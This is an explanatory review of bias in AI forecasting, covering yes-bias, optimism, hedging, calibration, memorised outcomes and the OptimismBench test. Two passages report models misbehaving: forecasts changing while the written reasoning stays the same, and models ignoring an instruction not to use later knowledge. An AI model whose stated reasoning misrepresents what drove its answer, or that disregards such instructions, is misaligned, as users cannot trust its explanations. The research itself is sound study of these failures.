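# Bias in AI forecasts and what disagreement between AI systems shows about it

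## What does it mean for an AI forecast to be biased?

Bias in an AI forecast is a tendency to err in the same direction across many questions. A forecast here is a probability (a 30% chance of a recession next year) or a number (inflation of 2.8%) that an AI system gives for something nobody yet knows. Companies and private users ask for such figures, and several organisations test how accurate they are. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes one such test, ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

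The best AI systems forecast well. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy on ForecastBench between a system from the investment firm Bridgewater and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. But an accuracy score does not show whether a system's forecasts tend to be too high or too low. A user who relies on many forecasts loses fairly little if the errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth, but if most fall on one side, all the plans based on those forecasts will be skewed in the same direction.

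### From text to a probability

A language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. Although nobody asks it for forecasts at this first stage of training, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) gave a reason to expect sensible probabilities from it in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model puts 70% of its weight on one answer across a group of questions, and that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the weight would improve the model's predictions of text, so training should close the gap wherever the correction is easy to learn. They proved part of this argument and tested the whole on factual and mathematical questions, sampling many answers to each and using the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In models that had completed only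 the first stage, confidence closely matched accuracy. The questions had known answers, though, so the result carries over to future events only by analogy.

Most people use models only after post-training, which tunes them to be helpful assistants. Nakkiran and colleagues found in experiments that this tuning broke the match between confidence and accuracy, as did having the model write out its reasoning before answering. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to one cause. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a confident guess can only help the score. That would make models overconfident. In forecasting, however, Alur and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models too cautious. Both may be right, since recalling a fact and judging a future event are different tasks.

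When a user asks a model for the chance of a recession, the reply "30%" is generated text and may not match what the model's internal state encodes about the question. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a forecasting model's internal activity and got far better calibrated probabilities from them than from the figures the model wrote. The model's written reasoning was also unreliable. In 23% of the cases where removing influential news articles from the prompt had a large effect, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is therefore a better way to look for bias than reading the model's explanations.

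A model has no information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, unless someone supplies it. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events after the cutoff, even the best model only modestly beat a constant forecast equal to the overall share of questions that resolved yes. If the training text covers an event, a model may reproduce the outcome instead of forecasting it, which would hide any bias. For that reason, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends testing models on events that haven't happened yet.

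Many systems fill the gap with web search. In Alur and colleagues' system, several copies of a model work on a question separately. Each searches the news, chooses its next query based on what it has found, and ends with a probability. A supervising model then looks for points where the copies disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and produces a single probability, which goes through a final statistical correction. Bias can enter at any of these steps, so it is a property of the whole system (the language model together with its search tools, instructions and settings).

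An AI system may give different answers when asked the same question twice. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn. The resulting differences are usually small. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a GPT-5.4 system five times on 50 Polymarket questions and reports that the probabilities for a single question had an average standard deviation of 0.041, or about four percentage points. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), which gave a model 6,075 cases three times each, about 96% of the variation was between cases and very little was between repeats. Alur and colleagues found this to be a bigger problem in runs with search, where one run may miss an article that another finds.

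### Error, bias and scatter

An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the bias is the average signed error over many questions. Spiro (2026) uses these definitions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. If forecasts for four events are 70%, 40%, 60% and 30%, and only the first happens, the signed errors are −0.30, +0.40, +0.60 and +0.30, which average +0.25. The bias also equals the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, which here is 50% minus 25%, or 25 percentage points. The signed error for a quantity is calculated the same way, so a forecast of 2.8% inflation against an outcome of 3.1% has a signed error of −0.3 percentage points.

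Scatter, unlike bias, is error with no consistent direction. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate the difference with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 25%. A forecaster who wrongly takes the chance of heads to be 60% is biased, because they answer 36% in every round and averaging over more rounds does not reduce the error. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the game's first toss shows scatter, answering 0% in some rounds and 50% in others, which averages out at the correct 25%. A forecaster who hears the real first toss also alternates between 0% and 50%, but this variation is not an error because it follows the outcome.

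A system is calibrated if events happen as often as its forecasts say they will. If it gives 70% to fifty events and 35 of them happen, it is calibrated at that level. A system can have no bias and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives 80% to fifty events, of which 30 happen, and 20% to another fifty, of which 20 happen. The system is badly overconfident, but its bias is zero because its forecasts are 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second.

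The Brier score measures overall accuracy as the average squared gap between probability and outcome. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The four forecasts above score (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.175. On 64 live market questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it, which is worse than always answering 50%.

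Li and colleagues use a standard formula to split the score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, resolution is the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty is the difficulty that comes from how evenly the outcomes divide. For the overconfident system, the parts are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.25, so the score is 0.28. The split also shows why calibration is not enough. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a forecaster who always gives the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated and still tell the user nothing about the question at hand.

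The Brier score equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the signed errors. For the four forecasts, that is 0.0625 + 0.1125 = 0.175. Because squaring removes the sign, two systems with the same score may be biased in opposite directions.

### Optimism, yes-bias and hedging

Optimism is bias toward the outcome people would welcome, and pessimism is bias toward the one they would not. Yes-bias means giving too high a probability to whatever event the question names, good or bad. Hedging keeps probabilities too close to 50%, and overconfidence puts them too far from it. These biases can be impossible to tell apart on a single question.

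Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30% for "Will there be a recession?" and 70% for "Will the economy grow?" This example treats the two questions as exact opposites, which is slightly too simple.

| Model | "Will there be a recession?" | "Will the economy grow?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Optimistic | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Yes-biased | 40% | 80% | 120% |
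| Hedging | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The yes-biased model looks pessimistic to a user who asks about a recession and optimistic to one who asks about growth, though it isn't biased toward good or bad news. Asking both questions reveals the bias before the outcome is known, because the two probabilities add up to 120% instead of 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to Donald Trump winning an election and 0.7 to someone else winning it.

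The sum reveals only yes-bias, because the optimistic model's answers add up to 100% and look coherent. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asks models separately for the chance that a venture succeeds and the chance that it fails, and names both patterns. A model shows "compound overclaim" if it rates both success and failure above 50% on average, and "classical optimism" if it rates success above 50% and failure below 50%.

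The hedging model is harder to identify, since a pessimistic model could give the same 40% and 60%. A question where the bad outcome is more likely than not can distinguish them. If the evidence supports an 80% chance that a struggling company will go bankrupt, a hedging model will forecast less than 80% and a pessimistic model will forecast more.

Alur and colleagues say their own system hedges, so an event with a true chance of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. In one case, the model estimated a 98% chance that a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month, then subtracted a point as a hedge against unknowns. When the researchers pushed their averaged forecasts away from 50%, using a formula that turns 60% into about 67%, the Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Hedging would probably explain only part of that gain, because averaging several forecasts also draws them toward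 50%.

Hedging toward 50% can also look like yes-bias. If a model gives 25% to events that each have a 10% chance, its bias is +0.15. If the set also includes an equal number of events with a 90% chance, and the model gives those 75%, the average bias is zero. A positive average error on yes-or-no questions therefore shows that the forecasts were too high on average for those questions, but not why, and the result depends on how the testers chose the questions. Paleka and colleagues found that questions written from news articles would mostly resolve yes, presumably because newspapers report what happened, and they had a model alter names and details to offset this. Models also don't always lean toward yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for a lean toward agreement in classification tasks and found a lean toward "no", and in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical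 Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) the direction depended on the model.

### One miss and a hundred questions

The direction of a forecast's error on a single question is not evidence of bias. Any forecast between 0% and 100% turns out too low if the event happens and too high if it does not, so the direction depends only on the outcome. Suppose a system gives a recession a 20% chance and the recession comes. The system may still be perfectly calibrated, because events with a true chance of 20% happen one time in five. One event can refute a forecast only if that forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. Satopää and colleagues call separating bias from noise on a single event "difficult, arguably impossible".

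Many questions make it possible. Say a system answers 100 of them with an average forecast of 45%, and 33 resolve yes. The bias is 0.45 − 0.33 = +0.12. Is that a lean or bad luck? The individual errors vary widely, and a standard deviation of 0.45 would be ordinary. Little of it need be the system's fault: events either happen or do not, and even a constant forecast of 33% would have errors with a standard deviation of 0.47. What matters is how far chance can move the average. The usual measure is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions:

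0.45 / √100 = 0.045

Two standard errors either side of +0.12 give a range from +0.03 to +0.21. The range excludes zero, so the lean is detectable. With 25 questions and the same average error, the standard error is 0.45 / √25 = 0.09 and the range is −0.06 to +0.30. A system with no lean could easily produce that result. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, and detecting a lean of 0.05 would take more than 300 questions.

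These figures hold only if the questions are independent, and often they are not. Forecasts on ten questions about one election, for example, may all be wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction that counts a group of questions as one observation if their scores are perfectly correlated. If the 100 questions covered 20 topics with five such questions each, the standard error would be 0.45 / √20, or about 0.10, and a lean of +0.12 would no longer be clearly distinguishable from chance. *ForecastBench* (2024) notes that its own tests treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate how certain it is that one model differs from another. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) adds that the approximation used to calculate such ranges is unreliable below a few hundred questions. The 100-question result is decent evidence of a lean, but the exact limits of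 its range are less reliable.

### Why asking again does not help

For someone who relies on one system, bias is a more serious fault than scatter, because averaging repeated answers easily reduces scatter but doesn't remove bias. Suppose the evidence supports 33%, but the system's answers centre on 45% and vary from run to run with a standard deviation of four points, about the same as in the GPT-5.4 runs. A single answer will typically land between 41% and 49%, and the average of 16 answers between 44% and 46%. The average is much steadier but still about 12 points too high. Measured as a squared difference, as in the Brier score, the expected gap from 33% shrinks by less than a tenth with the 15 extra queries.

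Studies of averaging are consistent with this. Alur and colleagues modestly improved their Brier score, from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140 for the average of ten. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of human forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Repetition can even mislead users, who may take five nearly identical answers as a sign of accuracy.

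A bias of known size is easy to correct. In the example with 100 questions, subtracting 12 points from every forecast would lower the Brier score from about 0.217 to 0.203. But the correction requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes on similar questions, which most users do not keep. They could consult a second system instead, but this helps only to the extent that its bias differs from the first system's.

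## Which way do AI forecasts lean when checked against what happened?

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, runs regular tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI systems ("bots") and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

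The teams may still differ in skill despite the statistical tie. In the spring 2026 round, which was almost as close, Metaculus estimated from 99 shared questions that the bots' true score was between 4.87 points per question below the professionals' and 2.37 points above it. The tie applies only to the strongest bots. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

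Other tests give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) presents its conclusion as tentative because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. In September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

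An accurate system can still be biased, because a small bias adds only its square to the Brier score. Suppose a system has a Brier score of 0.100 and its forecasts are five points too high on average. Removing the bias would improve the score only to 0.0975, a difference few tournaments could detect. But a company that used the system to assess 400 risks would expect 20 too many of them to happen.

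### Yes-bias on Metaculus questions

In 2025 Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions had resolved between January 2019 and December 2025, and at least 20 people had forecast each one. The models saw each question's title and background and had to reply with a single number and no explanation.

All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average. The bias was +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini, so GPT-4o's average forecast was about 12 percentage points above the share of events that happened. These biases are unlikely to be due to chance. The Brier scores imply a standard error of about 0.017 for each model, so even Claude's bias is about four standard errors from zero if the questions are independent.

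Hedging alone could produce a positive average if most of the events did not happen. But hedging leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged, and Spiro found that events the models gave about a 50% chance typically happened less than half the time. Yes-bias describes this pattern better than Spiro's term, overconfidence, because a forecast of 50% is not confident. The study cannot separate yes-bias from optimism, because Spiro grouped the questions by topic, not by whether people would welcome the event.

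The lean explains little of the models' overall inaccuracy. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.183, Claude's was 0.161 and Gemini's was 0.182, compared with 0.084 for the combined forecast of Metaculus users. Subtracting each model's average bias from all its forecasts would improve its score by no more than 0.02. Most of the gap arises because the models failed to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

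These are old models, and nobody appears to have published the same measure for the leading models of late 2026. Newer tests tend to report the size of calibration errors but not their direction. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), for example, measured the accuracy and expected calibration error of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models on 287 questions. Expected calibration error is the average size of the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, whether positive or negative. As Cho and Koshiyama point out, a model with a poor score on this measure could be optimistic, pessimistic or neither.

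*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in mathematics with its results. The probabilities averaged 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine conjectures (10.3%), a bias of +0.51. The probabilities were still somewhat informative. In a random pair of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. The model was judging its own ability, which is a different task from judging world events. The result also cannot separate yes-bias from a bias toward welcome outcomes, because success was both the event the question named and the welcome outcome.

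The instructions in a forecasting system may offset a lean in the underlying model. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots requires one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". It also includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. For most questions, the status quo is that the event does not happen, so this advice should lower the forecasts. Spiro's prompt contained nothing similar.

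### Did the models learn the lean from people?

Spiro also compared the models' errors with those of Metaculus users on questions that resolved before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when few people could have consulted a language model. The table gives the bias for each topic, averaged across the three models.

| Topic | Questions resolved before ChatGPT | Models' bias | People's bias before ChatGPT |
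|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 | +0.079 | +0.001 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +0.074 | +0.068 |
| Health | 34 | +0.121 | −0.016 |
| Society | 31 | +0.167 | +0.133 |
| Technology | 16 | +0.249 | +0.250 |

Both groups overestimated technology questions most, and the correlation between the two patterns is 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text.

The evidence for that is weak. Because there are only five topics, even a correlation of 0.87 is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Without the 16 technology questions, the correlation falls to about 0.55. On the 60 questions that resolved after ChatGPT came out, it was −0.28, but with so few questions, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

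The errors of people and models are also measured against the same outcomes. If unusually few of the 16 technology events happened, both groups would show a large positive error on that topic, even if neither leaned toward yes in general. The same caution applies to Spiro's finding that the three models' errors correlate with one another. Models learn from what people write, so they may well have picked up human biases, but this comparison is weak evidence that they did.

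### Optimism about stock returns

Stock returns are a useful test of optimism because yes-bias cannot affect a question that asks for a quantity and names no event. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock. They asked for the next month's expected return, a low figure that the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. They drew 500 random cases from 1926 to 2023 and got usable answers for 485.

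The forecast returns averaged 2.0% a month, while the returns that followed averaged 1.12% and the past returns in the prompts averaged 1.38%. Compounded over a year, 2.0% a month is about 27% and 1.12% is about 14%. Monthly stock returns vary so much that the difference between forecasts and outcomes was not statistically significant in this sample (p = 0.11). The difference between forecasts and past averages was significant, and Chen and colleagues say an earlier run with 10,000 prompts also showed a highly significant difference between forecasts and outcomes.

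Fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's expected returns were negative. This explains only part of its upward bias, because its middle and upper forecasts were also too high compared with past averages. The overestimate was largest for stocks with poor past returns. When asked instead for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o gave answers that averaged 4.11%, which compounds to more than 60% a year.

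The high figures, by contrast, were too low. Returns should have exceeded them in 10% of cases but did so in 19.3%. The low figures were nearly right, with 11.4% of returns below them. GPT-4o's forecasts were optimistic about the average return, but they underestimated how often individual stocks make very large gains.

Other prompts did not correct either error. Chen and colleagues tried four. Three told the model to think step by step, to choose a suitable statistical model, or to avoid human biases, and the fourth drew on research into how people misjudge returns. The expected returns were still 0.56 to 0.87 percentage points above the past averages, compared with 0.61 for the original prompt, and the model's high estimates were still too low. Asking for the probability of each range of returns makes human forecasters less optimistic, but it did not help GPT-4o.

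The format of the data did change the forecasts. When the researchers replaced the list of numbers with a chart of the past year's returns, GPT-4o's forecasts were above the past average. When they used a chart of the stock's price instead, the forecasts were below it. The average forecast differed by 1.76 percentage points between the two charts, about three times the original lean. A correction designed for one format could therefore make forecasts worse in another.

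All these results come from GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview, but only on whether the whole stock market would rise or fall over the next six months. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Green, describes language models in general as too optimistic about returns, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

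### Hedging or overconfidence?

Studies disagree about whether AI forecasts are too cautious or too bold. Alur and colleagues found that their system hedged. Li and colleagues also describe hedged predictions from the Claude models they tested, which saw only the wording of each Polymarket question. But they cite a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Those models mostly did worse than a constant forecast equal to the overall share of events that happened.

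Access to search may explain some of the conflict. Without search, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.36, worse than a constant forecast of 50%, so its forecasts were too far from 50% for the information behind them. The same system can apparently hedge when it has good evidence and be overconfident when it has none. But search cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' Claude models also had no search and scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on events after their knowledge cutoffs. The two tests used different models and questions.

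The type of question also matters. GPT-4o's 80% ranges for stock returns were too narrow and held only 69.3% of outcomes. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns in the prompt would have held 78.0%. People can do much worse. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which chief financial officers' 80% ranges held only 36% of market returns. In the study of mathematical conjectures, the model was overconfident at every level of stated probability. It assigned probabilities of 80% to 89% to eight of the conjectures but resolved only three.

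Training can also improve a model's calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model to search for evidence and forecast, using about 2,100 questions. The model's expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models in the test. This drop doesn't show whether the original model was hedging or overconfident.

A single system may be too cautious on most questions and overconfident on a few. *AI Forecasting in 2026: What 11 Analyses Say*, a review by Metaculus of its own and others' research, reports that among the prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, bots with upper and lower limits on their probabilities tended to score better (r = 0.48). This is probably because a bot sometimes misreads a question or relies on old news and gives a near-certain answer that is wrong. One such error can wipe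 out a season's gains, so limits could help even a bot that is usually too cautious.

### When the model already knows the outcome

Researchers often test models on past events because they can compare the forecasts with the outcomes immediately. If the training text contains those outcomes, the results are distorted, a problem economists call lookahead bias.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tested for this with a question that contains no evidence. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date. The model had to state whether the share price went up or down that day, or answer "unknown". They measured recall as the total probability the model assigned to "up" and "down". For example, when asked about Kodak on 29 July 2020, a day its shares soared after news of a large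 government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

Recall was at least 95% in about 23% of cases from before the cutoff, but it never reached 0.01% in 7,806 cases from 2024, after the cutoff. To check whether this memory affected forecasts, the researchers showed the model news headlines and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price. Before the cutoff, the answers predicted the next day's return better when recall was high. That advantage disappeared after the cutoff, so some of the model's apparent skill was memory.

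Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably work. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the current US interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. The prompt told the models to use no other knowledge from the three years before the forecast date or from any time after it. The researchers then repeated the request with the same figures but changed the date to February 2030. If a model follows the instruction, the two sets of forecasts should match. All three models failed the test for all three quantities. A model might respond to a date for some other reason, but the forecasts changed much less between dates that were all beyond the models' knowledge.

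Leaks also make Spiro's figures harder to interpret. Spiro flagged 154 of the 568 questions as likely leaks because all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. Spiro argues that leaks make the measured bias too small, since a model that remembers the outcome makes almost no error. That is true only if models remember that an event didn't happen as well as they remember that one did, and they may not, because news mostly covers things that happened.

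Suppose 40 of 100 events happen, and a model with no bias gives every event 40%. If the model has memorized the outcomes of 20 events that happened and gives those 100%, its average forecast rises to 52%. The measured bias is then +0.12, about the same as GPT-4o's, although the model has no general lean toward yes. Removing those 20 questions raises the measured bias to +0.15, because only 20 of the remaining 80 events (25%) happened, while the average forecast for them is 40%. Leaks could therefore have made Spiro's estimates too high or too low.

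Leaks distort some tests more than others. The Claude models that Li and colleagues tested had slightly worse Brier scores on questions that resolved before 2025 (0.196 to 0.220) than on those that resolved after June 2025 (0.183 to 0.192), the opposite of what remembering many of the outcomes would produce. But the models did relatively better on prominent events before the cutoff than after it, which suggests they remembered some of the best-known outcomes.

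The safest test uses events that happen after the model's training. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* asked for all forecasts as of 1 July 2026. Without search, the best model scored 55 on an accuracy index where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, which suggests that the models did not already know the outcomes. FutureEval is safer still because it collects forecasts before the events occur. Metaculus publishes data from the FutureEval tournaments, which researchers could use to calculate signed errors for current models.

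## Can optimism be measured before the outcome is known, and does post-training cause it?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 until 2035, when the model that made it will be long out of use. OptimismBench, a test by Cho and Koshiyama, tries to avoid the wait by asking models for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%. The test finds real differences between models, but its score is closer to a measure of yes-bias than of optimism.

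### How OptimismBench works

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, home life, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a university student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The researchers asked each model for the chance that the student passes and, in a separate request, for the chance that the student does not pass. They asked each model each question five or ten times.

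The score is the success answer minus what the failure answer implies about success:

score = success − (100 − failure)

Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative score as pessimism. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic.

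As a control, the researchers used 15 questions that stated the probability, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the figure correctly and scored zero. The models can therefore treat an event and its opposite consistently, and the inconsistency appears only when they have to estimate the probability themselves.

### What the score measures

Without the brackets, the formula is success + failure − 100. The score is the amount by which the two answers add up to more than 100%, so it measures yes-bias but not optimism.

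If a venture has an even chance of success, a model that gives 70% for success and 30% for failure is optimistic but scores 0, while a model that gives 60% for both scores +20 even though it favours neither outcome. The paper's opening example is a model that rates a startup's success at 70% and its failure at 15%, which scores −15 and so counts as pessimistic. GPT-5.4 also counted as pessimistic in the exam scenario, where it gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, for a score of −8.

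Two numbers describe any such pair of answers. One is the chance of success that the answers jointly imply, which is the average of the success answer and 100 minus the failure answer:

implied success = (success + 100 − failure) / 2

The other is the number of points the model adds to whichever outcome the question names. This number is half the score. For the model that answers 60% twice, the implied chance of success is 50%, and it adds 10 points to each answer. Optimism would change the implied chance but not the score.

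Cho and Koshiyama give the average success and failure answers for six models, from a smaller set of runs, so the implied chance can be calculated. The scores below are the published ones and may differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Model | Success | Failure | Score | Implied success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
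| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |

The scores span about 21 points, but the implied chances of success span only five. The models also rank differently on the two measures. Haiku and Gemini Pro count as optimistic in the headline result, but they imply a slightly lower chance of success than Sonnet, which counts as pessimistic. Haiku's positive score comes entirely from its high estimates of failure.

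This calculation assumes that a model adds the same amount to both answers. If Haiku inflated only its failure answers, its actual estimate of success would be closer to 50% than to 47%. The six implied chances are so close together that their exact order means little.

Cho and Koshiyama recognise part of the problem. They describe GPT-5.4-mini's pattern as joint inflation rather than directional optimism, and they call the score a measure of internal consistency. But they still count GPT-5.4-mini among the 14 optimistic models.

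If positive scores mostly reflect yes-bias, the negative scores of Opus and Sonnet reflect a bias toward "no". Other tests have found biases in both directions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on 480 pairs of opposite questions. Jev answered "yes" to both questions in 31 pairs and "no" to both in one. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that most of its five models favoured "no" on English questions, even when the question was "Do you disagree?" and "no" meant agreement.

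### Why outcomes are still necessary

Even the implied chances do not show which models are optimistic, because the scenarios are invented and nobody can check how many of the students passed or shops made a profit. Sonnet's 47.3% would be too optimistic if 40% of such efforts succeeded in real life, and GPT-5.4-mini's 50.8% would be too pessimistic if 60% did.

Sonnet's failure estimates average close to 50%, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as nearly accurate. But 50% is only the middle of the scale. A student who has attended most classes and reviewed the material, for example, probably has a better than even chance of passing.

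*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a different test that also works without known outcomes. The model estimates how likely a good or bad situation is for an abstract person and then for itself. Both questions describe the same situation, so a constant bias toward yes cancels out when the estimates are compared. But the test only measures whether a model gives itself better odds than it gives others. A model could show no such difference and still overestimate every company's prospects.

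### Does post-training change the lean?

Each model's score is stable, whatever it measures. Cho and Koshiyama ran the scenarios in six languages with 17 models. The standard deviation between models was 7.2 points, compared with 1.5 points between languages for the same model. GPT-5.4 stayed between +9.0 and +11.5, and Sonnet between −9.1 and −7.7. Changing the temperature moved the scores of four models by less than a point. Writing about "you" or "your friend" instead of a third person changed the scores by less than two points in the two models tested, so sycophancy probably isn't the main cause.

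To find out where the differences come from, the researchers compared 11 base models, which had completed only the first stage of training, with the chat models that companies made from them. Each pair has the same design and initial training, so a difference in score points to post-training.

| Model | Base score | Chat score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
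| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

After post-training, all five Qwen scores fell and all four Llama scores rose. Most of these changes are large compared with the margin of error for a single model in the main test, which is two or three points. Post-training can clearly change how a model answers such questions, and the direction of the change differs between model families.

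The paper's stronger claim, that post-training sets the sign of the bias, fits Llama better than Qwen. Three of the four Llama scores went from negative to positive. Of the five Qwen scores, two stayed positive, and one started negative and became more negative. Two of the five ended up further from zero, so post-training didn't simply make the Qwen models more neutral either. The small Qwen3 chat models scored lower than both of the "pessimistic" Claude models, so negative scores are not unique to Anthropic's models.

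If rises and falls were equally likely, five falls out of five would happen one time in 32, and four rises out of four one time in 16. But the models in a family probably share much of their post-training, so the nine results are closer to two independent observations. They are weak evidence of what post-training does at other companies.

Some of the change may also come from learning to follow instructions. Only about 60% of the answers from the two largest Llama base models were usable, and only 11% of those from the Mistral base model. A base model that ignores the word "not" would give the same answer to both questions. If that answer were 33%, the score would be −34, almost exactly the score of the smallest Llama base model. In that case, post-training would have made the model better at processing the wording of the questions without changing how optimistic it is.

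The 11 pairs are evidence that post-training changes yes-bias, but its effect on optimism is still unknown. None of the pairs is among the six models in the earlier table, so the paper does not show whether post-training changed the implied chance of success. Anyone could calculate this from the responses, which Cho and Koshiyama have released in full.

The researchers suggest that the families differ because of what their training rewards. Qwen's post-training gives weight to truthfulness, while Llama's gives more weight to helpfulness, which earlier studies have linked to overconfidence. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

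Calibration studies support the idea that the type of post-training matters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% but also raised expected calibration error by 13.1%. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of a Mistral model and a version trained to imitate good answers were both better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers.

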